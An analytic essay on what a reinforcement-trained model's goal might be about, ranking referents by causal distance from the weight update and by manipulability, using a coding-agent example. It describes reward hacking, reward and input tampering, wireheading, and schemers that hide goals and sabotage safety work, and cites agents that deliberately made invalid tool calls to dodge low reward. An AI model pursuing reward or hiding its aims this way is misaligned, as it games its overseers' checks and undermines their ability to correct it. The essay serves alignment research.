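# Causal distance, manipulability and episode-boundedness: three ways to order what a trained model's goal is about

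## The things a trained model's goal could be about

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, some process scores the result, and training software adjusts the system so that actions that scored well become more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models that have already learned to predict text into assistants and into agents that work through a task on their own. Developers can infer from a high score that the model behaved in a way that the scoring process rewards, but not what the model was aiming at, because quite different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A model might aim at the score, at the approval of the person who judges it, at carrying out its instructions, or at some result in the world.

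A goal's referent is the thing the goal is about. Differences in referent may not be visible during training, but they start to matter when circumstances change. For instance, when a model works unsupervised and nobody scores it, a model that wanted the score has reasons to act differently from one that wanted the result. "Want" can be understood here through the definition of motivation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), in which a model seeks X if it tends towards actions that it expects to lead to X. The paper offers this definition as a description that helps to predict behaviour, and does not claim that a model contains a part that resembles a desire. Whether training produces models that pursue reward at all is in dispute, but the possible referents need names before anyone can test for them.

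### From an action to a changed model

The steps are easiest to see in a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trains one. The agent receives a written prompt x and a codebase in an isolated computing environment. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and reads the response. It then chooses its next action based on the prompt and all the actions and responses so far. The model assigns each possible action aᵢ a probability π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), where yᵢ is the response to action aᵢ. When the agent stops, an evaluation of its work produces a number, the reward. The training software stores this number and uses it to change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities.

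Cursor runs several attempts at each problem before it updates the weights. Training methods of this family compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If four attempts receive 7.2, 9.8, 9.4 and 5.6, the average is 8.0, so the weight update, which is the reinforcement, makes the actions in the best attempt more likely (with a weighting of +1.8) and those in the worst attempt less likely (−2.4). The final reward applies to every action in an attempt, including the notes in which Cursor's agent summarises its progress, so a pointless habit can gain strength by accompanying a good solution. A motive can gain strength in the same way. The update depends on the model's actions and their reward, and whatever aim led to those actions tends to become more influential along with them.

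### A coding agent and five candidates

Mallen and Shlegeris work with a simplified coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second neural network that judges outputs in place of a human. The attempt worth 9.8, for example, might have passed nine tests and got 0.8 from the reward model.

Developers combine test results with scores from a learned reward model. A test gives only a pass or a fail, so two failed attempts look the same even if one was nearly right. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) add in *SWE-RM* that tests from real software projects are often too specific, and that some are unrelated to the problem. Their reward model reads the whole record of an attempt and gives a score between 0 and 1. An attempt that resolves the problem earns 1 plus that score, an unfinished attempt earns the score minus 0.5, and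 any other attempt earns the score alone. An agent trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 51.8% for one trained only on test results. With the reward model alone, progress was quick at first and weaker later, probably because no tests corrected its wrong scores. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), similarly recommends relying mainly on test results and adding learned scores where those results are sparse.

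Suppose, then, that an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice. The agent receives a written task: find out why this happens when the connection is slow, and fix it. Twelve tests run on its code, and a reward model scores the result. A human rater also reads a sample of the finished fixes while training goes on, and the developers use these verdicts to keep the reward model up to date. Later the shop installs the software and people buy things with it. After thousands of such tasks, the model could have a goal about any of the following:

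- the reward register, the place in memory that holds the number the update will use
- the reward-model score
- the live rater's verdict, that is, the approval of the person who reads the fix
- the task specification, the written request that the code is supposed to satisfy
- working software in users' hands, here a checkout that charges each customer once

A model's goal could also be about passing the tests, and some entries on the list can be divided further. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the reward that the update uses from the copy that goes into a log file. A model that raised only the logged copy would gain no reinforcement by it. Gao (2022) goes further in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, arguing that once the computer that runs the training is part of the world the model can act on, there is no well-defined "reward" for a model to care about. There are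 only particular facts, such as the number in a certain register or the state of a certain transistor. I don't think this is a reason to drop the register from the list, but it does mean that "the model wants reward" is an incomplete description until someone specifies which fact is meant.

The live rater can be an ordinary user rather than an employee. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns its users' responses into reward and can release a newly trained version of its agent every five hours.

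### Why training rarely separates them

In ordinary training the five referents are correlated. If the agent fixes the fault, the checkout works, the code does what the request asked, the rater approves, the reward model gives a high score, and the register stores a high number. If the agent does the repair badly, all five are usually worse.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a reward process in which information about the model's behaviour comes in, an evaluator turns it into a reward, a computer stores the reward, and the update uses it. These parts vary closely together during training. For example, a coffee-making robot whose sensor data look good will normally also get a high reward. Carlsmith therefore groups them as "reward on the episode", where the episode is roughly the span of consequences that training pressures the model to care about.

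The grouping is convenient, but Carlsmith also warns that models which value different parts may generalise very differently. One might interfere with sensor readings, another might manipulate the human or reward model evaluating it, and another might alter numbers in a database. (Gao's glossary, *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022), distinguishes such kinds of tampering.) The models may also differ after training, when the coding agent is given a task with no reward model attached. An agent that cares about the shop's customers has the same reason as before to fix the checkout, whereas the goal of one that cares about the reward-model score no longer has an obvious object. Mallen and Shlegeris think it is truly unclear what such a model would do, though it may well act as if it were still in training.

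Goals can differ in this way even when they have the same referent, such as a reward model's score. A model might care about the score that this year's reward model would give, even after the developers have retired it. Or it might care about the score that the current reward model actually gives. A goal about the actual score gives the model a fairly clear incentive to interfere with the evaluation. Carlsmith finds the behaviour harder to predict when the goal is about a hypothetical score.

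More varied training can separate some of the things a model's goal could be about. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. The standard remedy is to add situations in which the substitute goal and the intended one diverge, such as levels with the coin somewhere else. This may fail when the substitute is the judgement of the grader (whatever assigns the score). A model that predicts the grader well also earns high reward in the new situations, so training does not penalise it. Højmark and colleagues therefore altered what models believed about the grader, and found that checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 often sided with the grader against users or developers.

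Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a related conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They treat reward as a message that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, rather than by what the reward referred to, and no observation can refute this.

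The correlation does break in places, and developers sometimes notice. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its agent made an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the low reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Neither habit helped users. Passing tests and being useful can also diverge. Cursor finds that public benchmark scores often track real-world usefulness only loosely, partly because the benchmarks mostly check whether code functions, while developers also care about readability, speed and cost.

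Breaks like these give training some influence over what the model's goal is about, though not always in the direction the developers would like. Suppose one of the shop's twelve tests is faulty and requires the wrong behaviour. An agent that wants a working checkout passes eleven, while an agent that wants reward also writes code to satisfy the faulty test, passes all twelve, and gets stronger reinforcement.

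### Carlsmith's four classes of model

A model can value a thing terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares an employee who simply likes getting good performance reviews with one who wants good reviews to get a raise, and the raise to buy a nicer house. Nobody could tell the two apart on an ordinary working day. The method of Højmark and colleagues is not designed to separate these motives in models. It detects any model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, whatever the reason.

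A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands how its training works and values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake. A schemer also understands its training and aims at reward, but as a way of getting power later, for itself or for other AI systems. In the usual story, getting high reward keeps training from changing the schemer's goals, so it still has them when it can act on them freely. A model could also seek reward for other instrumental reasons. Carlsmith mentions one that wants its designers to get raises, which would not make it a schemer.

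Models in the remaining classes do not aim at the reward process. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins. A training saint's goal is to get gold coins. A misgeneralised non-training-gamer's goal is to get gold things in general, which led to the same behaviour as long as coins were the only gold things available. Where gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins, the training saint still collects coins, while the other model collects cupcakes and gets less reward.

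These classes do not correspond one-to-one with the five referents. A coding agent is a reward-on-the-episode seeker if it wants the number in the register, the reward-model score or the rater's approval for its own sake. An agent that wants to satisfy the written task, or wants a working checkout, might be a training saint or might have misgeneralised, depending on what the reward process rewards. Carlsmith concedes that the border between the reward process and the thing it rewards blurs quickly. A working checkout could even be a schemer's goal, if the agent cared about the shop's software over the next twenty years and performed well in training to gain the power to look after it.

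Carlsmith expects that a real model's goals could mix several of these motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris also take seriously the possibility of a "kludge", a bundle of narrow motivations that together earn high reward. For example, a coding agent might care about passing tests when a task has them and about tidy-looking code when it doesn't, without a single goal that explains both.

Carlsmith considers schemers the most frightening of the four. A reward-on-the-episode seeker is also dangerous and would take control of the reward process if it had the chance. But its goal doesn't extend past the episode, and it will reveal bad intentions if doing so earns reward. A schemer has reason to keep hiding its intentions, and may sabotage safety work while it does. In 2023, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands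 its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods.

### One line or several

One way to order the things a model's goal could be about is along a single line, from reward itself to the real world. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports that motivations further downstream, meaning further along the chain of causes and effects that runs through reinforcement, tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice. This trend makes the single line appealing, because if it held for every referent, a developer who knew what a model's goal was about could tell how dangerous the goal was from its position on the line.

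The shop's coding agent gives a reason to doubt that the three orderings agree. The reward register is causally very close to the weight update, but an agent in an isolated environment may have no way to influence it. The rater is further from the update, but a confident summary of a mediocre fix might be enough to win approval. The register would then rank first by closeness to the update, and the rater would rank first by ease of influence. How long the goal lasts is a separate question, since a model's goal could be a high number in the register for this task only or for all time.

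The far end of the line is no easier to interpret, because it includes both a goal the developers hope for and one they dread. A checkout that works for its customers lies out in the world, and so does whatever a schemer wants power for. Can all five referents be placed on one line, and could anyone tell from a model's place on it how dangerous the model is?

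## Ranking by causal distance from reinforcement

One way to order the referents is by how far each lies from the weight update on the causal path from an agent's work to that update. Mallen and Shlegeris map this path in their behavioural selection model, a diagram of what causes a motivation to gain strength in training and what happens as a result. They built it to predict which motivations training is likely to produce, so a goal's position in the diagram should help us predict whether training will strengthen the goal and how an agent with that goal will behave later.

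### The causal graph for a coding agent

The behavioural selection model starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. In a cleaning robot, for example, one pattern might make the arm reach out whenever rubbish appears in the middle of the camera's view. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the AI acts differently because of it. As an illustration of how to measure this, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest disabling the pattern and comparing the probabilities of the AI's actions:

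influence = KL(probabilities with the pattern disabled ‖ ordinary probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose that half of the time a coding agent reads the tests before editing anything, and that without a certain pattern it would do so only a tenth of the time. The pattern's influence in that situation, measured by KL, is about 0.37. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence, and a pattern is "fit" to the extent that it leads to its own selection.

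A motivation to seek some result X is one such pattern. To see how fit it is, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the shop's coding agent, whose actions come at the start, the main arrows are:

- a correct fix → tests passed
- tests passed → number in the reward register
- reward-model score → number in the reward register
- number in the reward register → reinforcement
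- reinforcement → influence in deployment, the period when the AI does useful work
- influence in deployment → long-run power → whatever the agent wants power for
- tests passed and reward-model score → copy of the reward in the log file

In principle, one can work out which actions a pattern favours, then follow the arrows on the causal graph to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. If the pattern is a motivation to pursue X, one can instead find X on the graph, without predicting individual actions. An agent that is good at getting X will increase X and some of its causes, because it can only reach X through its actions. If X or one of those causes also leads to reinforcement, pursuing X strengthens the motivation to pursue it.

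Suppose the faulty test is still among the twelve, and four attempts at the double-charging task each come from a different motivation. The average reward of the four attempts is 12.0.

| Motivation behind the attempt | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault correctly | 11 | 0.6 | 11.6 | −0.4 |
| Pass the tests | 12 | 0.4 | 12.4 | +0.4 |
| Please the reward model | 10 | 1.0 | 11.0 | −1.0 |
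| Get a high reward | 12 | 1.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 |

The update weakens the motivation the developers wanted. This is a general feature of the behavioural selection model, because wherever the reward is flawed, some other motivation can lead to more reward than the intended one.

The prediction depends on implicit priors as well as fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris use this term for everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. One source is the training on text that precedes reinforcement. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this stage teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. An agent may also finish training without trying a trick that would have been rewarded, in which case the reward cannot reinforce it. Other priors favor opposing kinds of motivation.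 A single goal that applies everywhere may take less of the network to represent than many separate ones, but narrow habits are quicker to act on because they need less reasoning.

### Where different kinds of goal sit

A reward-seeker's goal is the number in the reward register or something just before it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers several neighbouring positions in this ranking. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in deployment. They allow this degree to vary with the situation, so the same model may rely on a rough sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training.

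An influence-seeker's goal comes after the training update. It wants its own motivations to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, and it will accept a lower reward where that helps. Mallen and Shlegeris use "fitness-seeker" for reward-seekers, influence-seekers and any other agent whose goal is influence in deployment or a close cause of it. Redwood Research adds an agent that cares only about the return on its current action.

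A schemer's goal is further along the causal chain, among the effects of having influence, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the long run. On the double-charging task, a competent schemer would earn 13.0, like the reward-seeker. It can be less fit in other cases, though. If it saw a better route to paperclips, it might copy its weights out of the developers' computers or do safety research badly on purpose, and training or the developers might then remove it. It also has to reason from its distant goal back to the present task. Redwood Research suggests that the part of this reasoning that checks whether reward is still the best strategy might gradually disappear if it never changes anything during training, leaving a fitness-seeker.

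Some experimental evidence suggests that training can strengthen goals of this kind. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) first gave a model traits that made it follow the rules less when it believed nobody was monitoring it, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance but not scheming. The gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew, and so did the share of monitored episodes in which the model reasoned about oversight as a means to an end. Compliance earned the reward whatever the motive, so motives such as avoiding shutdown grew stronger too. Because the researchers instilled the traits themselves, the experiment is evidence about how such goals grow, not how they start.

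Kludges consist mostly of goals on the near side of the update. A desire to pass tests, combined in the right proportions with a desire to please the reward model, would also earn 13.0. Some parts of a kludge may rarely matter, such as a willingness to satisfy faulty tests, and others may be habits that directly favor particular actions. Kludges do worse on unfamiliar tasks. If an agent knows what earns reward on a new kind of task but has no narrow motivation that fits it, training will strengthen more general motivations instead. But developers might compute reward in only a handful of ways, in which case one motivation for each could be enough.

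Reward-seekers, schemers and well-balanced kludges can therefore be about equally fit, even though their goals are at different places in the causal graph. Training does not favour a goal just because it is close to reinforcement.

### Counting arrows

Mallen and Shlegeris call something "close" to selection if it explains much of the variation in selection through a mechanism with few nodes in the causal graph. The number of nodes is a poor measure of closeness because it depends on how much detail the person drawing the graph includes.

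The correct fix is three arrows from reinforcement, since it leads to tests passed, then to the number in the register, then to reinforcement. The live rater's verdict is four arrows away, since it changes the reward model, which changes later scores, then later numbers in the register, then later reinforcement. The correct fix is therefore closer. But someone could draw the testing in more detail. The correct fix determines how the code responds during each test, the responses determine which tests pass, the test software writes the results to a file, and the training software reads the file to compute the reward. The correct fix is now five arrows from reinforcement, so the rater's verdict is closer, even though the training is the same.

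Philosophers have noticed the same difficulty elsewhere. *Causing is Achieving* (2023) points out that "smoking caused the cancer" leaves out a long chain of events. The paper holds that no steps separate some causes from their effects, however finely anyone describes them, as when someone kicks a ball and it travels away. Few causal links in a training system are like this, because almost every arrow in its causal diagram stands for software that a programmer could break into further steps.

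*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) shows that what counts as a direct effect depends on how detailed the causal graph is. A person's youth affects a photograph of them, which affects what an image classifier predicts. If youth is the only feature on the graph, its whole effect on the photograph is direct. If the graph also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect runs through them, and with enough features the direct effect falls to zero. The total effect stays the same.

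This suggests relying on the other half of the definition, how much variation a referent explains. That amount does not depend on how many steps someone draws, but it changes during training. Suppose the number of tests passed initially has a variance of 4, the reward-model score has a variance of 0.04, and the two are independent. Tests then account for 4/4.04, or 99%, of the variation in reward. Once the agent passes all twelve tests on every attempt, the reward-model score accounts for all the variation. By this measure, "tests passed" starts out close to reinforcement and ends up infinitely far away, even though the arrows in the causal diagram are the same.

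### Screening off

A better candidate is the relation that statisticians and philosophers call screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it with a barometer. A fall in the barometer often comes before a storm, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer tells them nothing more about the storm. In symbols, C screens off A from B if

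p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C).

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who introduced the term "screening off", used this relation to define when one event lies causally between two others. It can order referents in the same way. X is closer to reinforcement than Y if X screens off Y from reinforcement and Y does not screen off X. For the coding agent, the number in the register screens off the tests because, with the other attempts in the group held fixed, the weighting depends only on that number, regardless of how many tests passed.

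Redrawing the graph in more or less detail does not affect this ordering. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) describes the standard way to remove a node from a causal graph. A single arrow replaces each chain of arrows that ran through the node, and a double-headed arrow joins any two nodes of which it was a hidden common cause. The smaller graph has fewer arrows, but it implies the same screening-off relations among the remaining nodes.

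The drawback is that many pairs of referents have no order. For example, the number of tests passed and the reward-model score are parallel causes of the reward, so neither screens off the other from it. If the agent passes eleven tests, its reward could be anything from 11 to 12, depending on the reward-model score. If that score is 0.6, the reward still depends on the number of tests passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case, in which two events have two common causes and stay correlated after conditioning on only one of them. The number in the register and the copy in the log file are two such events. They stay correlated given the number of tests passed, because the reward-model score also affects both.

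The parallel causes also leave the correct fix and the tests passed without an order. If reward came from tests alone, the correct fix, the tests passed and the number in the register would form a chain, and screening off would rank them. But this agent's reward model also reads the code, so among attempts that pass eleven tests, the correct ones may still score higher. The tests therefore do not screen off correctness. Of the six pairs among the register, the tests, the reward-model score and the correct fix, only the three that include the register have an order.

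Suppose again that reward comes from tests alone. The register then ranks first only if it sometimes holds a number that the tests did not produce, because of a bug or because the agent changed it. If the computer always stores the right number, the tests predict the update as well as the register does, and each screens off the other. Wu and Robeva exclude ties like this by assuming that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

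Adding an omitted cause to a model of a process is different from drawing the process in more detail. In the simplest version of the behavioural selection model, reward screens off everything before it from influence in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that real developers also test a model before release, and may retrain it or hold it back if they dislike what they find. An agent's behaviour in those tests then affects its influence in deployment without passing through the reward register. The register still comes first if the ordering measures closeness to the weight update, but if it measures closeness to influence in deployment, the register no longer screens off everything else, and influence-seekers may be fitter than reward-seekers.

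### Upstream, downstream and off the path

Goals far from reinforcement on the causal graph can be either upstream or downstream of it, but a ranking by distance alone groups them together. For example, a correct fix that the tests detect is upstream of reinforcement, while long-run power is downstream.

A goal's causal distance from reinforcement affects how much an agent must work out to do well in training. An agent that wants to fix faults correctly can earn reward without knowing that training exists, because good fixes tend to pass tests, but one that wants long-run power has to understand that reward now leads to influence later and act on this competently. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect the fitness of distant downstream goals to depend more on how well the AI makes decisions. At the upstream extreme, where a motivation points directly at an action, the agent has almost nothing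 to work out.

"Seeking resources" can describe a goal either upstream or downstream of reinforcement. An agent might gather resources within a coding task because they help it finish the task, or it might seek them in the long run for purposes that come after training. Mallen and Shlegeris place the first goal upstream and the second downstream. They also note that developers could deliberately aim for a downstream goal, such as ensuring that the AI behaves well in deployment. An agent with that goal would have the same reason as a schemer to perform well in training, so a downstream goal is not necessarily bad.

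Some referents belong on neither side. The copy of the reward in the log file resembles the barometer, since it rises and falls with the number in the register but has no effect on reinforcement. Whether training strengthens an agent's motivation to get a high logged number depends on what the agent can do. If its best option is to pass more tests, both numbers rise and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log file, it might write 100 there while the register still holds 11.6, and the edit does not strengthen the motivation. Counting the steps from the log back to the tests and forward to the register would not distinguish between these two outcomes.

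The task specification is also off the path. The developers write it before the agent starts, and this agent cannot edit it, so none of its actions can affect reinforcement by changing the text. A goal "about the specification" is usually a goal that the code should match it. That match is upstream of reinforcement only to the extent that the tests or the reward model detect it. If the shop asks the agent to leave the page layout alone, and nothing checks the layout, following that instruction earns no reward.

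A rater's approval can be on or off the causal path to reinforcement. Suppose the developers collected one person's ratings last year, trained the reward model on them, and never asked that person again. Those ratings helped cause today's score, but the agent cannot change them. Any approval the person might feel for today's fix has no effect on reinforcement. It correlates with a high score only because the same things, such as tidy code and a clear summary, produce both. A live rater's verdict, by contrast, can affect reinforcement by changing the reward model, which affects later scores.

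In ordinary training, working software in users' hands is also off the causal path to reinforcement. A correct fix makes the tests pass and later makes the checkout charge each customer once, but what happens to the customers doesn't affect the weight update. Cursor creates that link by turning its users' responses into reward. Without a link like this, two of the five referents, the task specification and the working checkout, don't have a causal distance from reinforcement in the sense that the register does.

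Mallen and Shlegeris give two further examples. In the first, developers want an AI to speed up AI research over many years. They can't wait for the result, so they might reward each step according to how promising it looks. An agent that came to care about the long-run result would have a goal that neither causes its reward nor follows from it. The result and the reward are correlated only because the developers designed the reward that way. The second example is a "wireheader", which cares about certain activity inside its own network that training has tied to success, somewhat as humans care about feeling happy. It would mostly behave like a fitness-seeker, but would also accept a machine that produced the activity directly.

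### Are goals further downstream more dangerous?

*Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, bases the trend on a comparison of idealised agents, in which reward-seekers look safer than influence-seekers and schemers. Redwood Research says it only weakly holds its ratings of how likely each agent is to take over the world, so the case for the trend depends on the reasons behind it.

Causal distance matters partly because it affects whether an agent has reason to hide its goal. A reward-seeker has little to lose by revealing itself if it gets its reward first, so it would accept an honest offer of reward for misbehaving, for example. An influence-seeker or a schemer has reason to hide because it loses what it wants if the developers retrain or withdraw it. Developers can make this worse by repeatedly removing the agents that misbehave visibly, since they may end up with one that cares about not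 being removed.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives other reasons, comparing fitness-seekers with what it calls classic schemers. Many fitness-seekers want things that humans could easily give them, such as a high number in a register, while a classic schemer needs control of the whole world's resources to satisfy its goal fully. Fitness-seekers are also selfish, so a reward-seeking copy of an AI would report another copy's misbehaviour if it were rewarded for doing so, whereas copies of a classic schemer share a goal and have reason to cooperate. These differences are smallest for influence-seekers. An AI that wants to do the most important work in deployment is relatively hard to satisfy, and it may cover for other copies because the developers might withdraw all of them together.

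*Fitness-Seekers* suggests that goals far upstream of reinforcement may be less dangerous than reward-seeking. It gives the example of an agent that has learned to hard-code the expected answers to faulty tests. Such an agent has little ambition, and its behaviour may stop forming a coherent plan in unfamiliar circumstances, where an agent that understood and wanted reward could look for new ways to get it. The upstream goal still causes harm, but the harm is more limited, such as a checkout that passes its tests but charges people twice.

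These arguments are plausible, but they depend largely on ambition, selfishness and a reason to hide, which do not follow strictly from a goal's position. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that some kludges would motivate a model to take over the world when the opportunity came, even though the kludges' parts lie upstream. A schemer might also have good values, but Mallen would still worry about it because it would resist correction. This supports part of the downstream claim even where the goal itself is harmless. The trend gives no prediction for referents off the path, such as the logged reward or the customers' experience.

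A goal may also change after training. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the behavioural selection model, objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main forces shaping the motivations of powerful AIs. In a 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection was the most important omission and might even be the dominant cause. Mallen also stressed cultural spread. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from the selection of their ancestors, and the same could become true of AIs that share memories and learn from one another.

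*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a goal could start right next to reinforcement and end up far downstream of it without another weight update. A reward-seeker in deployment may find strong evidence that nobody is scoring it, reconsider what it should want, and adopt an ambitious goal. Other copies could then pick up that goal from a shared memory file. Long-term goals have an advantage here because an agent that cares about the distant future has reason to recruit others, while one that wants a high reward on its present task does not. Redwood Research cites a milder precedent in the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as the trait spread from one exchange to another.

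## Ranking by how easily the model can influence the referent

A second way to order the referents is by manipulability, which is how easily a given model can change a referent without doing the intended task. This order can differ from the order by causal distance. The register is next to the weight update, but the coding agent can't influence it, whereas the rater is more distant but may be easy to impress.

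How easily an agent can influence the referent matters only if the agent would gain from the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes both conditions in its definition of an instrumental goal: the agent can cause an event, and the event increases the reward that the agent observes. An agent can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a coding agent that wants a high number in the register has a reason to overwrite it but no way to do so. One that wants the checkout to work may be able to flatter the rater but would gain nothing by it.

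### Having a reason

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test that needs only a diagram. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with a decision node D, where the agent chooses, and a utility node U, which stands for what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on some variable X only if the arrows lead from D through X to U:

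D → … → X → … → U

Their example is a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the recommender may have an incentive to change them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks. The recommender would benefit from controlling those too, but no arrow leads from its decision to them.

Formally, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal way of deciding, E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U] for some decision d. U_X(d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d, with everything else unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommender's best choice is an angry post, which 60% of users click. If the same post reached users in the mood that a calm post would have left them in, only 40% would click. Some of the clicks come from the change of mood, so the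 recommender has an incentive to cause it. If 60% clicked in both cases, the change of mood would be a side effect.

For the coding agent, what lies on such a path depends on its goal. If it wants a high number in the register, it has a reason to influence the tests and the reward-model score, but not the logged copy. An agent can also have a reason to influence the reward process without having a goal about it. Suppose the agent only wants customers to pay once, and the shop only installs software that passes all twelve tests. The tests then lie between the agent's actions and the customers, so the agent has a reason to satisfy even the faulty test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of path in its test for intention, and proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving its utility.

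These diagrams are better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the actual effect may be zero. Everitt and colleagues also point out in *Agent Incentives* that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. The diagrams don't distinguish a referent that the agent could change in four steps from one that would take four million.

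### When the agent can influence what it is learning to want

The shop's developers keep updating the reward model with the live rater's verdicts, so what counts as a good fix is partly undecided while the agent works. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

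Suppose that the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows:

E[R | π] = E[R | π′] for all policies π and π′

A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled.

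A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the result. Armstrong and colleagues' chess example shows the danger more clearly. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Both reward functions remain equally likely, so the swap isn't rigging in the formal sense. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

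Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents in different squares, where every move reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to answer "banker", the agent could have walked straight to the money for a total of 9.9. Instead it detoured to ask her and got 9.5, because it could count the banker's reward in full only after hearing the answer. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money, because it could count half of the banker's reward as long as it hadn't asked. It valued the result at 4.9, but the result was worth −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given it.

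A coding agent in a similar position might avoid showing a fix to a rater who is likely to ask for something harder. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and making such modifications is a live rater's job. The rater's own preferences may change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions an AI can alter, and compares eight natural definitions of alignment. Each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

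### Gao's four cases

What would influencing the reward process consist of? *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates four things that people tend to describe with one word.

Specification gaming comes first. The agent brings about a real state of the world that the reward function scores highly, though its designers didn't mean it to. Writing code to satisfy the shop's faulty test is an example. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a boat race in which arrow tiles on the track pay a reward. GPT-5-mini began to step on and off a single tile instead of going round the track. It averaged 12.66 on a hidden measure of intended performance, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42. GPT-5-mini also collected less reward, 9.43 against 24.07, so its looping looks more like settling for a nearby gain than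 a determined pursuit of reward.

In input tampering, the agent changes the input to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area, and can add fake diamonds to its own view. A coding agent does something similar if its summary describes tests it never ran. Çağatan and Zhao used a tomato-watering game in which an agent can exploit its observations. GPT-5-mini seems to have done so, since its observed reward was 13.26 and its hidden score was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct seems not to have, since it got 5.01 on both.

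Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns inputs into reward, and leaves the inputs alone. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, two tiles store the values of a rock and a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but an agent that maximises reward perfectly will set both values to +1 and deliver both rocks and diamonds. The coding agent's equivalent would be to alter the tests or the reward model.

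In the last case, the agent leaves the evidence and the rule unchanged and overwrites the register that holds the resulting number. Gao reserves the word "wireheading" for this, and considers it about as close as an agent can get to maximising reward when the machinery of reward is part of the world it acts in. An agent can overwrite the register or change the reward function only in that situation. Input tampering requires only that the reward function observe the world imperfectly, and gaming can happen even if the reward function observes everything. Gao adds that a gaming agent cares about the real world in the wrong way, while in the other three cases the agent in various ways doesn't care about it.

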